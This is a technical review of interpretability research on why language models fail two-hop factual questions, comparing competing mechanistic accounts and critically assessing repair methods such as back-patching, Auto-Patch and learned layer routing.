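$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_t E_{x_t}\Big) W_{\text{proj}}$$

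Writing $W = E\,W_{\text{proj}}$, the score of the answer *c* for a two-hop question is

$$W_{a,c} + W_{r_1,c} + W_{r_2,c}$$

The relation terms are the same for every starting entity, so only $W_{a,c}$ can pick out the right answer. No training example pairs *a* with *c*. The link between them arises because training favours a matrix *W* with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), and such a matrix tends to reuse the same patterns across its rows. The row for *b* gives high scores to *b*, because of the identity examples, and to *c*, because of the second-hop facts. The row for *a* must also give a high score to *b*, and reusing the pattern from *b*'s row to do this also raises the score of *c*.

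Lin and colleagues prove that, in the one-relation version of the task, the right answer to every two-hop question scores highest if and only if training includes the identity examples.

For the Imagine question, the model learns to link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, without using Lennon as a subject. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. As they added relations, the ordinary GPT-2 model's accuracy fell along with the one-layer model's, which suggests that GPT-2 relied on much the same shortcut. The failed patch is therefore better evidence for a mismatch between the two forms than the successful fix is.

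Two other changes to training, smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay, recovered much of the accuracy lost on the harder versions. They also seemed to bring the states for (*a*, *r*₁) closer to those for *b*, as the mismatch account predicts. The evidence for this is two-dimensional plots with six examples per setting, and such plots can distort distances.

### A consistent form is not enough

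*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested whether its eight-layer model represents a bridge entity in the same way when different facts lead to it. In terms of the running example, the researchers took the layer 5 state produced by "the author of In His Own Write" and wrote it into the Imagine question in place of the state that represented Lennon there. They also swapped in a second relation from a question with another answer, so that the model couldn't rely on an answer it had already begun to form.

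Early in training, these swaps rarely led to the right answer. The success rate rose later, as accuracy on new two-hop questions improved. It rose first for states from facts that had also appeared in two-hop training questions, and then for states from facts the model had seen only on their own. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on the state at that position.

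By the end of training, then, the bridge entity was in the right place and in a form that worked for other second hops. The model still failed when the second hop was a fact it had seen only in isolation, because the upper layers had not learned to retrieve that fact from a hidden state.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also tested where the model retrieves facts, by blocking attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the relation token's attention to the entity greatly reduced accuracy when done in the lower layers but made little difference in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking the second relation's attention to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but cut accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. So the model retrieves a fact in its lower layers when the subject is a word, and in its upper layers when the subject is a hidden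 state.

If the two forms are the problem, training the upper layers on the word form should help. In one variant, the researchers took the input vectors for an entity and a relation, which normally enter the first layer, and fed them into layer 5 instead. When only the second hop was a fact seen on its own, accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100%.

But when only the first hop was such a fact, accuracy fell from more than 80% to about 6%, and when both hops were, it reached only about 4%. The researchers think the extra training pulled the bridge states towards the word form but interfered with the consistent representations the model had built for facts seen on their own. Training the upper and lower halves separately reduced the damage, and accuracy was 25% on the first kind of question and 15% on the second.

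### From invented facts to pretrained models

The strict version of the mismatch does not carry over to pretrained models. In the small model of Lin and colleagues, a state inferred from a description worked as a subject only after two-hop training. In Vicuna, nearly the same patch gave the right answer to half of the queries with the best choice of layers. Back-patching would also rarely repair an answer if early layers could not use late states.

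Lin and colleagues expected this difference because pretrained models learn to copy and restate text, which requires some link between a word as input and the same word as output. They tested for this link by having versions of the open model OLMo 2 from different stages of its training repeat a given token. This is a weak test, because the model can see the word it has to repeat, whereas in a two-hop question it must use an entity that it has only inferred. The ability to copy also can't be sufficient for answering two-hop questions, since the pretrained models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts could presumably copy text but failed to combine two of those facts.

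The synthetic facts are also random and follow one fixed pattern, while ordinary text mentions Lennon both as an answer and as a subject in many different sentences. This variety alone may not give him a single form. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, each entity was the subject of 20 facts and the object of about 20 others, but its two forms still had almost nothing in common after ordinary training.

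A milder version of the mismatch does appear in pretrained models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took states for named entities from Wikipedia sentences and substituted them for the state at "x" in prompts such as "The largest city in x". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, named a company's CEO in 48% of cases and a country's currency in 51%, averaged over source layers and counting a success at any target layer. Success was lower when the states came from late layers. The researchers suggest that late states represent less of the entity and more of the word the model is about to predict. If that is right, a late state for Lennon can still serve as the subject of a prompt, but less well than an earlier one.

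The division between lower and upper layers also has a parallel in pretrained models. Much of the work by Yao and colleagues concerns knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model's weights. One editing method, ROME, writes the new fact into an early layer, and another, WISE, writes it into later ones. They compared how often LLaMA 3 8B used an edited fact correctly in a multi-hop question:

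| Editing method | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 17% | 8% |
| WISE (later layers) | 50% | 67% |

Qwen2.5 7B shows the same pattern, although the difference for ROME is only about two percentage points. A fact in a later layer is more useful as a second hop, as expected from the synthetic models.

Yao and colleagues also developed an editing method called CaKE. Its training examples make the model use a new fact when the subject is given indirectly. One example says which of three people wears green and then asks for the citizenship of the person in green. After this training, LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 57% of the multi-hop questions about edited facts in one benchmark, compared with at most 28% for the other methods. This resembles the improvement from training the upper layers of the synthetic model on hidden states.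 But CaKE changes weights in every layer and uses more varied examples, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

It is less clear whether pretrained models also learn the shortcut that the identity bridge produced. Lin and colleagues trained several pretrained models further on single facts, then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as "the novel was born in the city of". When this training led a model to answer the full two-hop question correctly, it also made the right city more likely after the shortened prompt. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of a direct link from the novel to the city.

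But a model might also fill in the missing word "author" and go through the bridge entity. Yao and colleagues found evidence of this in LLaMA 3 8B. They selected questions that the model could answer with the first relation missing, and edited the first-hop fact so that it led to a different bridge entity. In about 65% of cases, the model then gave the new answer to the full question. The edit would probably not have removed a direct link to the old answer.

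## The view that the right answer is recalled weakly or loses to a rival

A model outputs whichever token scores highest at the last position, so it can retrieve Yoko Ono and still answer "John Lennon" if Lennon scores higher. It can also retrieve Ono too weakly for her name to score near the top. Researchers have proposed both explanations for failed two-hop answers, and a shortage of layers is not the main cause in either.

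### When the bridge entity outscores the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou studied the rivalry between names in *Back Attention*. Their example is "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Mozart's mother Maria and the answer is his father Leopold. Biran and colleagues would have written "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", which gives the model both relations before the starting entity. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model processes "mother" before it reads "spouse". Yu and colleagues say this order also makes the questions harder.

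They developed a method called logit flow, which traces a predicted name back to the layers and positions it came from. The method treats the output of each attention and feed-forward block as a sum of many small vectors, which they call neurons. For a neuron $v^l$ in a deep layer *l*, it measures how much adding that vector to the layer's input raises the log probability of the predicted token *s*:

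$$\text{Imp}(v^l) = \log p(s \mid v^l + h^{l-1}) - \log p(s \mid h^{l-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the logit lens computes from a vector. Neurons in shallow layers rarely raise the score of *s* directly, but they can activate attention neurons in later layers that do. Logit flow therefore takes the 300 most important attention neurons and measures how strongly each shallow feed-forward neuron activates them. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows where the prediction came from.

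Yu and colleagues first analysed 889 single-hop prompts, such as "Mozart's mother is", in LLaMA 2 7B. The lower layers at "Mozart" gather general information about him. The state there is the same whether "mother" or "father" follows, so it must contain information about both Maria and Leopold. At "mother" and at the last position, the deeper layers combine this information with the relation and give Maria a higher score than Leopold. The gap between their scores widens at these positions around layers 19 and 20, but hardly at all at "Mozart".

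So the upper layers at "mother" promote the name Maria, which is right if the next word is "is". They do the same when the sentence continues with "'s spouse", because the computation at "mother" has no access to later words.

To see whether this causes errors, Yu and colleagues compared the right answer with two rivals on 568 two-hop questions in which all three entities are people. The rivals were the bridge entity (Maria) and the answer to "e1's r2" (Constanze, Mozart's own wife). The right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the answer to "e1's r2" in 5.3%, so when the right answer lost, it lost to the bridge entity about nine times in ten.

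These figures come from ranking three candidates against each other, so they add up to 100% and don't show how often the model would have output a fourth name. The questions also favour this kind of error, since Maria is a person and so could be somebody's spouse. And the paper is inconsistent about which single-hop prompts the model had to answer correctly for a question to be included, so some of the errors may not be composition failures.

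### Why more information about the bridge can hurt

Yu and colleagues found that models relied more on the first relation's position, where they identify the bridge entity, when they wrongly predicted the bridge entity than when they predicted the right answer. They used activation patching, which replaces hidden states and measures the effect on the output. The position's importance was 1.7% for right answers and 5.4% for wrong ones in LLaMA 2 7B, 5.0% and 18.0% in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 11.2% and 21.5% in LLaMA 3.2 3B.

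In their explanation, layers 7 to 20 of LLaMA 2 7B turn a name into information about that person, and layers 20 to 31 combine this information with a relation to produce another name. When the model answers wrongly, the last position draws on the state at "mother" around layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to get from Maria and "spouse" to Leopold. These layers raise Leopold's score, but Maria's rises more because the state from "mother" already directly promotes Maria as an answer.

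Yu and colleagues write that their results "partially align" with the view that the first hop is resolved too late. In both accounts, information about Maria reaches the last position after most of the useful layers have run, but the accounts differ over what the remaining layers can do. Biran and colleagues suspect that those layers lack the second fact, and in the small model of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the upper layers had never learned to retrieve it from a hidden state. In the competition account, the upper layers contain the fact and retrieve it, but too weakly to beat a name that is already there.

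The comparison between right and wrong answers is less informative than it looks, because logit flow traces the name that the model predicted, which is Leopold in one group and Maria in the other. A position that promotes Maria will matter more when Maria is the name being traced. The maps are good evidence of where the wrong name comes from, but they can't show that the model would have answered "Leopold" if that source had been weaker.

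Yu and colleagues trained a fix called back attention, which raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8%, and that of four other models by 30 to 34 percentage points. They compared the fine-tuned models with the original ones, not with models fine-tuned without back attention, so the gains include any effect of fine-tuning alone.

### The same error with a different diagnosis

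*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) had already listed this mistake as one of three common types of error, calling it "incomplete reasoning". The model gives the result of the first hop as its answer. The study's explanation, however, is nearly the opposite, that the bridge entity emerges in the hidden states but not strongly or early enough to bring out the final answer. Strengthening the signal for Maria should help if that is right, but hurt if the model answers "Maria" because her signal is already too strong.

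In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They broke the model's computation down into features, which are components that each tend to respond to one concept, and had another language model sort the features into groups. For 97 of the prompts, one group corresponded to the bridge entity, such as Texas. Doubling that group's activity made the right capital more probable, and setting it to zero made it less probable, both for prompts the model had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong.

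The result counts against the idea that a strong bridge signal is harmful in general. Probabilities add up to one, so "Austin" could hardly have become more probable if the stronger signal had mainly raised the probability of "Texas". But Patel and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers became right, or whether the model knew both facts behind each wrong answer. A state is also an unlikely answer to a question about a capital, so the two answers may compete less here than Maria and Leopold do.

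A model may answer with the bridge entity even when it is the wrong kind of thing. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and asked two-hop questions that used the new fact as the first hop. In 25% to 56% of their errors, the models answered with the bridge entity from the new fact, for example "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Fine-tuning had trained them to produce "Japan" after a very similar description, so the bridge entity was probably a stronger rival than it would be for an ordinary fact.

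Shi then replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the state that the original model forms at the word "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The fine-tuned model should already have represented Japan at the patched position. In Qwen2.5 7B, the patch raised accuracy from at most 28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the person's old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

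This is probably because the two states do different jobs. One prepares the model to say "Japan", which competes with the answer, while the other represents Japan as something the model has just read, which helps it retrieve the head of state. If so, the form of the information about the bridge entity matters more than the amount, and the competition account is close to the view that the bridge entity is present in the wrong form. Timing still matters, since when Shi inserted such states into unedited models, they helped in the early to middle layers and failed in the late ones.

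### Recalling the answer before the bridge entity

The accounts so far assume that a model finds the bridge entity first and then uses it to find the answer. Liu and colleagues question this order in *Layer-Order Inversion*, pointing out that most of the evidence for it comes from two-hop questions written to fixed templates. They tested GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions that includes several wordings of each question and labels every intermediate entity.

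Composition failures became more common as the chains got longer. When LLaMA 3 8B could recall every individual fact, it still failed 41% of two-hop questions and 59% of four-hop questions. For GPT-J, the figures were 56% and 81%.

For the questions that the models had answered correctly, Liu and colleagues then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity was decodable. The table gives their results for LLaMA 3 8B. The last column covers only the questions for which both entities were decodable with Patchscopes.

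| Number of hops | First bridge entity, at the end of the starting entity (average layer) | Final answer, at the last position (average layer) | Questions in which the final answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer was on average decodable at an earlier layer than even the first of the three bridge entities. This could not happen if the model worked through the hops strictly in order. Liu and colleagues call the effect layer-order inversion.

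Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two-hop questions on average, which limits how much the finding can explain about failures like the Imagine one. The answer did come first in 37% of the individual two-hop questions, but some of these cases are probably noise. They note that decoding a shallow layer with Patchscopes often yields common countries and cities, which can match an entity in the question by chance.

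Filtering out the decoded texts least similar to the question shrank the gap for four-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and to 0.2 with another. In GPT-J, the final answer did not come before the first bridge entity on average for any number of hops. The effect is therefore clearest in one model on the longest chains.

### Recall across layers and across positions

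Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with their probabilistic recall-and-extract framework, which has two kinds of recall. In vertical recall, the feed-forward networks in successive layers add facts to the state at one position, as when the state at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon. In horizontal recall, the context accumulated along the prompt makes some entities likely at later positions. By the end of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" may together make Yoko Ono likely in the shallow layers, before the model has identified Lennon. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the answer from whatever the model has recalled.

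They write the probability of the answer as a sum over different routes. For a two-hop question *x*, their formula becomes

$$P(e_3 \mid x) \approx P(\text{hop} \mid x)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct} \mid x)\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct}, x) + \dots$$

The "hop" term is the route through Lennon, the "direct" term is the route from the whole context straight to Ono, and the dots stand for any other routes. Liu and colleagues do not estimate these probabilities, so the formula describes the account but does not test it.

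The direct route overlaps with what other researchers call a shortcut. Biran and colleagues screened out shortcuts before they tried back-patching, so the direct route may already have been unusually weak in the failures that remained.

Liu and colleagues tested whether shallow recall at the end of the prompt affects the output. They ran each question once normally and once with noise added to the starting entity. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the shallow layers at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than disturbing them at the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. They compare this early recall to human intuition, which can influence a judgement without being part of the reasoning.

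In LLaMA 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the starting entity. But when Biran and colleagues back-patched this model, patches at the last position repaired nearly half of its failures, more than patches at the first-hop position did. This is hard to explain as a boost to shallow recall at the last position, since boosting recall that has little influence shouldn't repair so many answers. The two results may still be compatible, because the noise experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

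Liu and colleagues attribute composition failures to two faults. The shallow layers recall too little about the later hops, especially at the last position. In the deeper layers, attention doesn't extract the answer strongly enough, so Patchscopes may decode it no more often than the bridge entities. The second fault looks much like the competition that Yu and colleagues describe. The evidence for both faults is that the right answer is harder to decode from the hidden states when the model answers wrongly, which nearly every account of these failures would predict.

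Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching as a boost to shallow recall. In their view, a state from a deep layer contains more about the later hops, and inserting it into a shallow layer makes the model more likely to recall the answer there. They offer this reading of Biran and colleagues' published results in an appendix and did not test it by patching. They describe their wider interpretation of intuition-like recall as "hypothesis-driven".

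### What each account predicts for a back-patch

All three accounts predict that copying a late state at the last position into an early layer can produce the right answer, so the pattern of successful patches at that position, from late layers to early ones, doesn't favour any of them. The accounts differ over what the patch supplies, and so over which failures it should repair.

| Account | What the patch supplies | Failures it should repair most often |
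|---|---|---|
| First hop resolved too late | Access to layers that hold the second fact | Those where the recorded state encodes the bridge entity |
| Competition | A stronger second retrieval, so that the answer outscores the bridge entity | Those where the model had answered with the bridge entity |
| Weak recall | Information about the answer in the shallow layers | Those where the recorded state already encodes something about the answer |

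The competition account makes the riskiest prediction, because a back-patch doesn't remove the rival answer. If a late state at the last position already promotes Lennon, the patch copies that signal to a lower layer. Yu and colleagues still expect patching into lower layers to help, because those layers can turn a name into information about the person, which later layers can combine with "spouse". On their account, a successful patch should raise Ono's score more than Lennon's. Biran and colleagues recorded only whether the generated text contained the right answer, so their repair rates can't show whether this happened.

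Stopping the last position from attending to "mother" in only the highest layers would separate competition from late resolution more cleanly. This should turn some wrong answers into "Leopold" if the late information mainly promotes Maria, but should correct none if the information arrives too late to be useful. The attention-blocking test by Biran and colleagues can't settle this, because for wrong answers it counted any change in the output, correct or not.

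The difference in word order also makes it hard to apply the competition account to Biran and colleagues' repairs. That account depends on the state at "mother" being the same in the single-hop and two-hop prompts. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the state at "Imagine" already reflects the word "spouse", so it doesn't necessarily promote Lennon as the next word. Biran and colleagues don't report how many of their wrong answers named the bridge entity, and the 42.4% figure doesn't measure this.

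Unlike the other two accounts, weak recall doesn't require a repair to involve the bridge entity. A back-patch could succeed by strengthening a weak representation of the answer, Yoko Ono, even if the model never represented the bridge entity, Lennon. This is consistent with the data, since Biran and colleagues could decode the right answer at the last position in many of the failures. They don't report whether back-patching repaired those same failures.

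The accounts also imply different results for single-hop questions. If back-patching strengthens recall, it should sometimes help the model state a single fact that it otherwise recalls too weakly. If it instead corrects the order of two retrievals, or helps an answer overtake a bridge entity, it has nothing to correct in a single-hop question.

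## What each repair must know in advance

Researchers can test these predictions on questions whose answers they already know. The published repairs are harder to use to improve the answer to a new question, because they rely on information that the person asking may not have.

Biran and colleagues point out that two methods older than back-patching require knowing the bridge entity in advance. Memory injection (Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2023) inserts a representation of the bridge entity into the model's computation. CREME, from *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, also starts from the bridge entity but corrects the model with knowledge-editing techniques. A user who already knows that the bridge entity is John Lennon could just ask who Lennon's spouse is, since the model answers that question correctly in any composition failure.

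| Knowledge assumed | In the Imagine question | Repairs that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity | John Lennon | Memory injection, CREME |
| Where the prompt divides into two hops | "The spouse of" and "the performer of Imagine" | Chain-of-thought Patchscope |
| The first-hop position | The last token of "Imagine" | Back-patching at t1 |
| The correct answer, to pick layers for each question | Yoko Ono | Chain-of-thought Patchscope, back-patching at t1 and at t2 |

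Dividing the prompt is easy when every question follows a template. It is harder for a question such as "Which artist did the man who sang Imagine marry?", where the words for the second hop surround those for the first.

### Copying a state and choosing which one to copy

Biran and colleagues write that back-patching "does not require any knowledge of the participating entities", which is true of the copying step. An experimenter can record the vector after layer 14 and write it in after layer 6 without knowing whether it represents Lennon, Ono or nothing in particular. Patching at the last position also doesn't require knowing how the question is built, but patching at the first-hop position requires finding where the starting entity ends.

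The reported repair rate does depend on knowing the entities, because finding a pair of layers that works requires comparing each output with the correct answer, "Yoko Ono". A user who didn't know the answer would have about 500 outputs from a 32-layer model, possibly naming several different women, and no way to tell which was right. Biran and colleagues fairly describe their rates as the potential of back-patching with the best layers.

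They also used the correct answers to select the failures. A user doesn't know which of the model's answers are wrong, so a practical method must also leave correct answers unchanged.

### Three different repair rates

Let $s_{q,p}$ be 1 if layer pair *p* gives the right answer to question *q*, and 0 otherwise. For *N* composition failures, three rates matter:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max_p s_{q,p} \qquad R_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q s_{q,\hat p} \qquad R_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q s_{q,f(q)}$$

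The best-pair rate is the repair rate that Biran and colleagues report. The fixed-pair rate applies one pair, $\hat p$, to all questions. For a fair test, the experimenter should choose that pair using a separate set of questions. The learned-rule rate uses a rule *f* that picks a pair based on the question or the model's hidden states, without using the answer. The fixed-pair and learned-rule rates cannot exceed the best-pair rate, but a learned rule can do worse than a fixed pair.

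An invented example with four failures and three layer pairs shows how large the difference can be:

| Failure | Layer 10 into 4 | Layer 14 into 6 | Layer 25 into 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | wrong |
| B | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The best-pair rate is 75%, since A, B and C each have a pair that repairs them. Each fixed pair repairs only one failure, or 25%. A rule that picks the right pair for A and B but not for C would reach 50%.

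The gap can be far larger with more pairs. LLaMA 2 7B has 496 layer pairs, and back-patching at t1 repaired 144 of its 351 failures, a published rate of 41%. The best single pair might have repaired all 144, or only one if 144 different pairs each repaired a different failure, so its rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 41%. It is probably not at the bottom of that range, because successful patches tend to cluster in certain layers.

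### One pair for every question

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* comes closest to a fixed-pair test on two-hop prompts, though it used weekday arithmetic instead of facts about people and works. The study tried 78 layer pairs at the last position in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 210 prompts, then tested the best two pairs on 420 new prompts.

Copying layer 16 into layer 13 gave 36.7% correct answers on the first set and 38.8% on the second. Copying layer 19 into layer 10 gave 33.3% and 40.0%, so the pair that did worse on the first set did better on the second. The order reversed again in a third run. These figures include prompts that the model could answer without patching, and the study doesn't report the model's unpatched accuracy on the same prompts. In a separate test, the model's two-hop accuracy was 36%. If that is a fair baseline, a fixed pair added only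 a few percentage points.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* also used the best-performing layer setting rather than choosing one for each question, but its questions were about images. It copied the states of all image tokens at once, in blocks of one, three or five layers, from the upper half of the model to the lower half. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average over three models and five tasks, which closed about a third of the gap between images and equivalent text. The gains were smallest for factual recall, at 0.3 to 2.4 points. This task is the most like a two-hop question, since the model must recognise something in the picture and then recall a fact about it.

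### Auto-Patch

Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, tried to repair two-hop answers without consulting the correct answer during the repair. Their method, Auto-Patch, always copies hidden states from layer 15 into layer 8 and uses a classifier to choose the positions. They tested it on LLaMA 2 7B with 1,024 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions.

Auto-Patch's training data came from patching one position at a time in each question and recording whether the model then gave the right answer. This produced 24,912 examples, about 24 per question, of which 23% were successes. The classifier is a support vector machine trained to predict success from the 4,096 numbers in the recorded hidden state. To answer a question, Auto-Patch runs the model once, applies the classifier to the layer 15 state at every position, and runs the model again with the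 selected states copied into layer 8.

The paper's description of the method defines a successful patch as one that makes the right answer more probable, but its description of the dataset defines it as one after which the model gives the right answer. Under the second definition, a patch that changes nothing is a success whenever the model would have been right anyway, so the classifier could learn to recognise easy questions instead of useful positions.

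| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B without a patch | 18.45% |
| Auto-Patch, average of three runs | 23.63% |
| Chain of thought | 27.44% |

Auto-Patch thus produced a net gain of about 53 correct answers on the 1,024 questions, a little over half the gain from chain of thought. That is about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong, compared with the best-pair rates of 41% and 42% that Biran and colleagues found for the same model. But Jan and colleagues did not check whether the model knew both facts behind each question, so many of the wrong answers may have come from missing knowledge, which a patch can't supply.

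The classifier was 81% accurate on test examples, but always predicting failure would have scored 76%. Its reported error rates imply that it selected about 17% of those examples for patching. When Jan and colleagues used it to answer questions, however, it selected all but one or two positions per question. The exceptions were usually the marker that opens the text, a symbol for an unknown token or a full stop. The paper doesn't explain this change.

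If every position receives its layer 15 state at layer 8, then layers 9 to 15 process the whole prompt twice. It passes through 39 layers instead of 32, much as in a looped transformer that repeats a block of seven layers. Auto-Patch came close to patching every position, so its gain is better evidence for repeating a fixed block than for choosing positions with a classifier. Patching every position without a classifier would have directly tested whether the classifier's choices help. Jan and colleagues mention a comparison with randomly chosen positions but give no figure for it.

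The classifier's training and test sets probably shared questions. Its 4,983 test examples are a fifth of the 24,912 examples, which suggests that Jan and colleagues split them by position rather than by question. With about 24 positions per question, almost every question would then have had some positions in the training data. They also report the solve rates for the same 1,024 questions and mention no others.

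This overlap means that Auto-Patch did not fully remove the need for correct answers. The overlap may have had little effect on the result, though, because a classifier that selects nearly every position can make little use of what it has learned about a particular question. Jan and colleagues also don't explain why they used layers 15 and 8. In a smaller test on 128 questions, with source and target always five layers apart, accuracy peaked with source layers 10 to 12.

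### Later attempts to choose layers without the answer

Later studies have tried to learn which layers a model should skip or repeat for a given question. They reroute the whole prompt, as Auto-Patch nearly did, and test other tasks rather than two-hop composition failures. They are still the best evidence of how much less effective a repair is when it can't use the correct answer.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, measured this loss on maths questions. They first searched for a successful sequence of layers for each question, using the correct answer to judge each attempt. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), an earlier paper with almost the same name, had searched in the same way. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, their search raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.2 3B from 28% to 68%.

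They then trained a small network on the successful sequences to predict one for a new question. On separate test questions, it raised accuracy from 33% to 35%, a gain of about 2 percentage points, compared with 40 when the answer was used to pick the sequence. Accuracy reached 51% when the network proposed five sequences and a question counted as correct if any of them gave the right answer, but picking the right sequence from the five again requires knowing the answer.

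*Dr.LLM* (2025) trained a small router for each layer to decide whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. In the maths test by Li and colleagues, this method matched the unmodified model on the easiest questions and did worse on the four harder levels.

Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, tested both methods on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, after retraining each on 490 MMLU questions. Averaged over seven models, the score was 66.0% without modification. The method of Li and colleagues scored the same because it had learned to leave the layers unchanged, and Dr.LLM scored 62.3%.

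Štefánik and colleagues' own method uses answers to example questions but not to the test questions. For each of 49 subjects, it searches for the layer sequence that works best on ten examples, then applies it to every test question in that subject. This is close to using a fixed pair. The method beat the normal run on two of the seven models and did worse on the other five, by up to 13 points. A version that switched to the new sequence only when the resulting answer had sufficiently higher confidence gained 1.4 points on average.

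Štefánik and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses between the normal run, the rerouted run and a chain of thought, again by confidence. The rule scored 71.2%, compared with 69.2% for always using chain of thought. At least one of the three methods was right on 81.6% of the questions. They conclude that the limit is "not the existence of a better computation but recognising it".

Their method did much better on a text version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. Using only the two or three examples that come with each puzzle, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 27% to 43%. But it lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 73% to 70%, so a rule that needs no test answers can work well, but not for every model.

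Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a similar contrast with a repair that doesn't repeat any layers. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B write a chain of thought for each question, then copied hidden states from the chain, one at a time, into a run that had to answer directly. They sorted these states by whether the copy produced the right answer, and calculated a direction from the failed states towards the successful ones.

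Turning the last hidden state of the direct prompt in that direction raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, above the 69% for chain of thought. But each question needed its own direction, and calculating that direction required the correct answer. Using one direction per task, averaged over the task's questions, left accuracy at 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average.

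### The cost compared with chain of thought

A single run can record the hidden states needed for every layer pair, so a full search at one position takes 496 more runs in a 32-layer model and 3,160 more in an 80-layer model. A user who knew the right pair would need only one more run.

When the patch is at the last position, even that run needn't be complete. The patch doesn't affect earlier positions, so the model could reuse their stored states and recompute only the last position. Copying layer 14 into layer 6 would then add eight layers of computation at that position.

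In a chain of thought, the model generates tokens one at a time, and each token passes through every layer. Naming Lennon before answering the Imagine question might take a dozen extra tokens, which in a 32-layer model means 384 passes through a layer at one position. Trying all 496 back-patches at the last position takes about 10,400 such passes, even if the model writes only the first token of each answer. The full search therefore takes about 27 times as much computation as this short chain, and the user still needs the correct answer to benefit from the search.

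Auto-Patch requires one extra run of the prompt, plus the classifier. That run processes all positions in parallel, so Auto-Patch should usually be faster than writing out a chain of thought, but it was less accurate in this test.

Learned rules can take even less compute because they choose the layers before the model runs. The network that Li and colleagues trained added 0.8% to the time of a normal run in a 24-layer Qwen model. Because it also skipped some layers, total time fell to 83% of normal on the easiest questions and 95% on the hardest. The method of Štefánik and colleagues needs up to 3,000 short runs per subject to find a sequence, but then adds only a few layers per question, while their chains of thought could use up to 10,000 tokens.

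Mehrafarin and Konstas report that their repaired model wrote 19 tokens per question on average, compared with 197 for chain of thought. The 19-token average excludes the computation needed to find the direction, for which the model must first write the whole chain and then make a patched run for each token in it.

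## Whether a search over layers would find right answers by chance

Searching every back-patch at one position gives a 32-layer model 496 chances to name Yoko Ono, and one success counts as a repair. Some successes may be accidents, where a patch disturbs the computation and the model switches to a different name that happens to be right. Biran and colleagues report no control patch to measure how often an uninformative patch succeeds, so their results can't show how much accidents contribute to the repair rate.

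### How much luck the search would need

A model with *L* layers has *L*(*L* − 1)/2 pairs in which the target layer is below the source layer. Suppose that each pair has the same small chance *p* of producing the right answer by accident, whatever the other pairs do. A search over *n* pairs then repairs this share of failures:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives the result for an accident rate of 0.1% per pair.

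| Layers | Models | Pairs | Repaired by accident | Reported repair rates, both positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 39% | 39% to 66% |
| 36 | Pythia 12B | 630 | 47% | 62% and 63% |
| 40 | LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 54% | 32% and 36% |
| 80 | LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 96% | 57% and 58% |

Biran and colleagues don't state how many pairs they ran, so the counts are the maximum for each depth.

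If patching one pair of layers had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, the effect would be too small to notice when testing that pair alone. With the same chance for each pair, a search over 496 pairs would repair almost as large a share of failures as the 41% that Biran and colleagues report for LLaMA 2 7B at the first-hop position.

The rate at which patches produce right answers by chance is unknown, and it probably varies a great deal between questions. A question about a spouse has thousands of possible answers, but one about a country's currency has only a few dozen plausible ones. If a patch merely makes the model swap one plausible currency for another, it will produce the right one far more often than once in a thousand attempts. Biran and colleagues don't report repairs separately for each relation.

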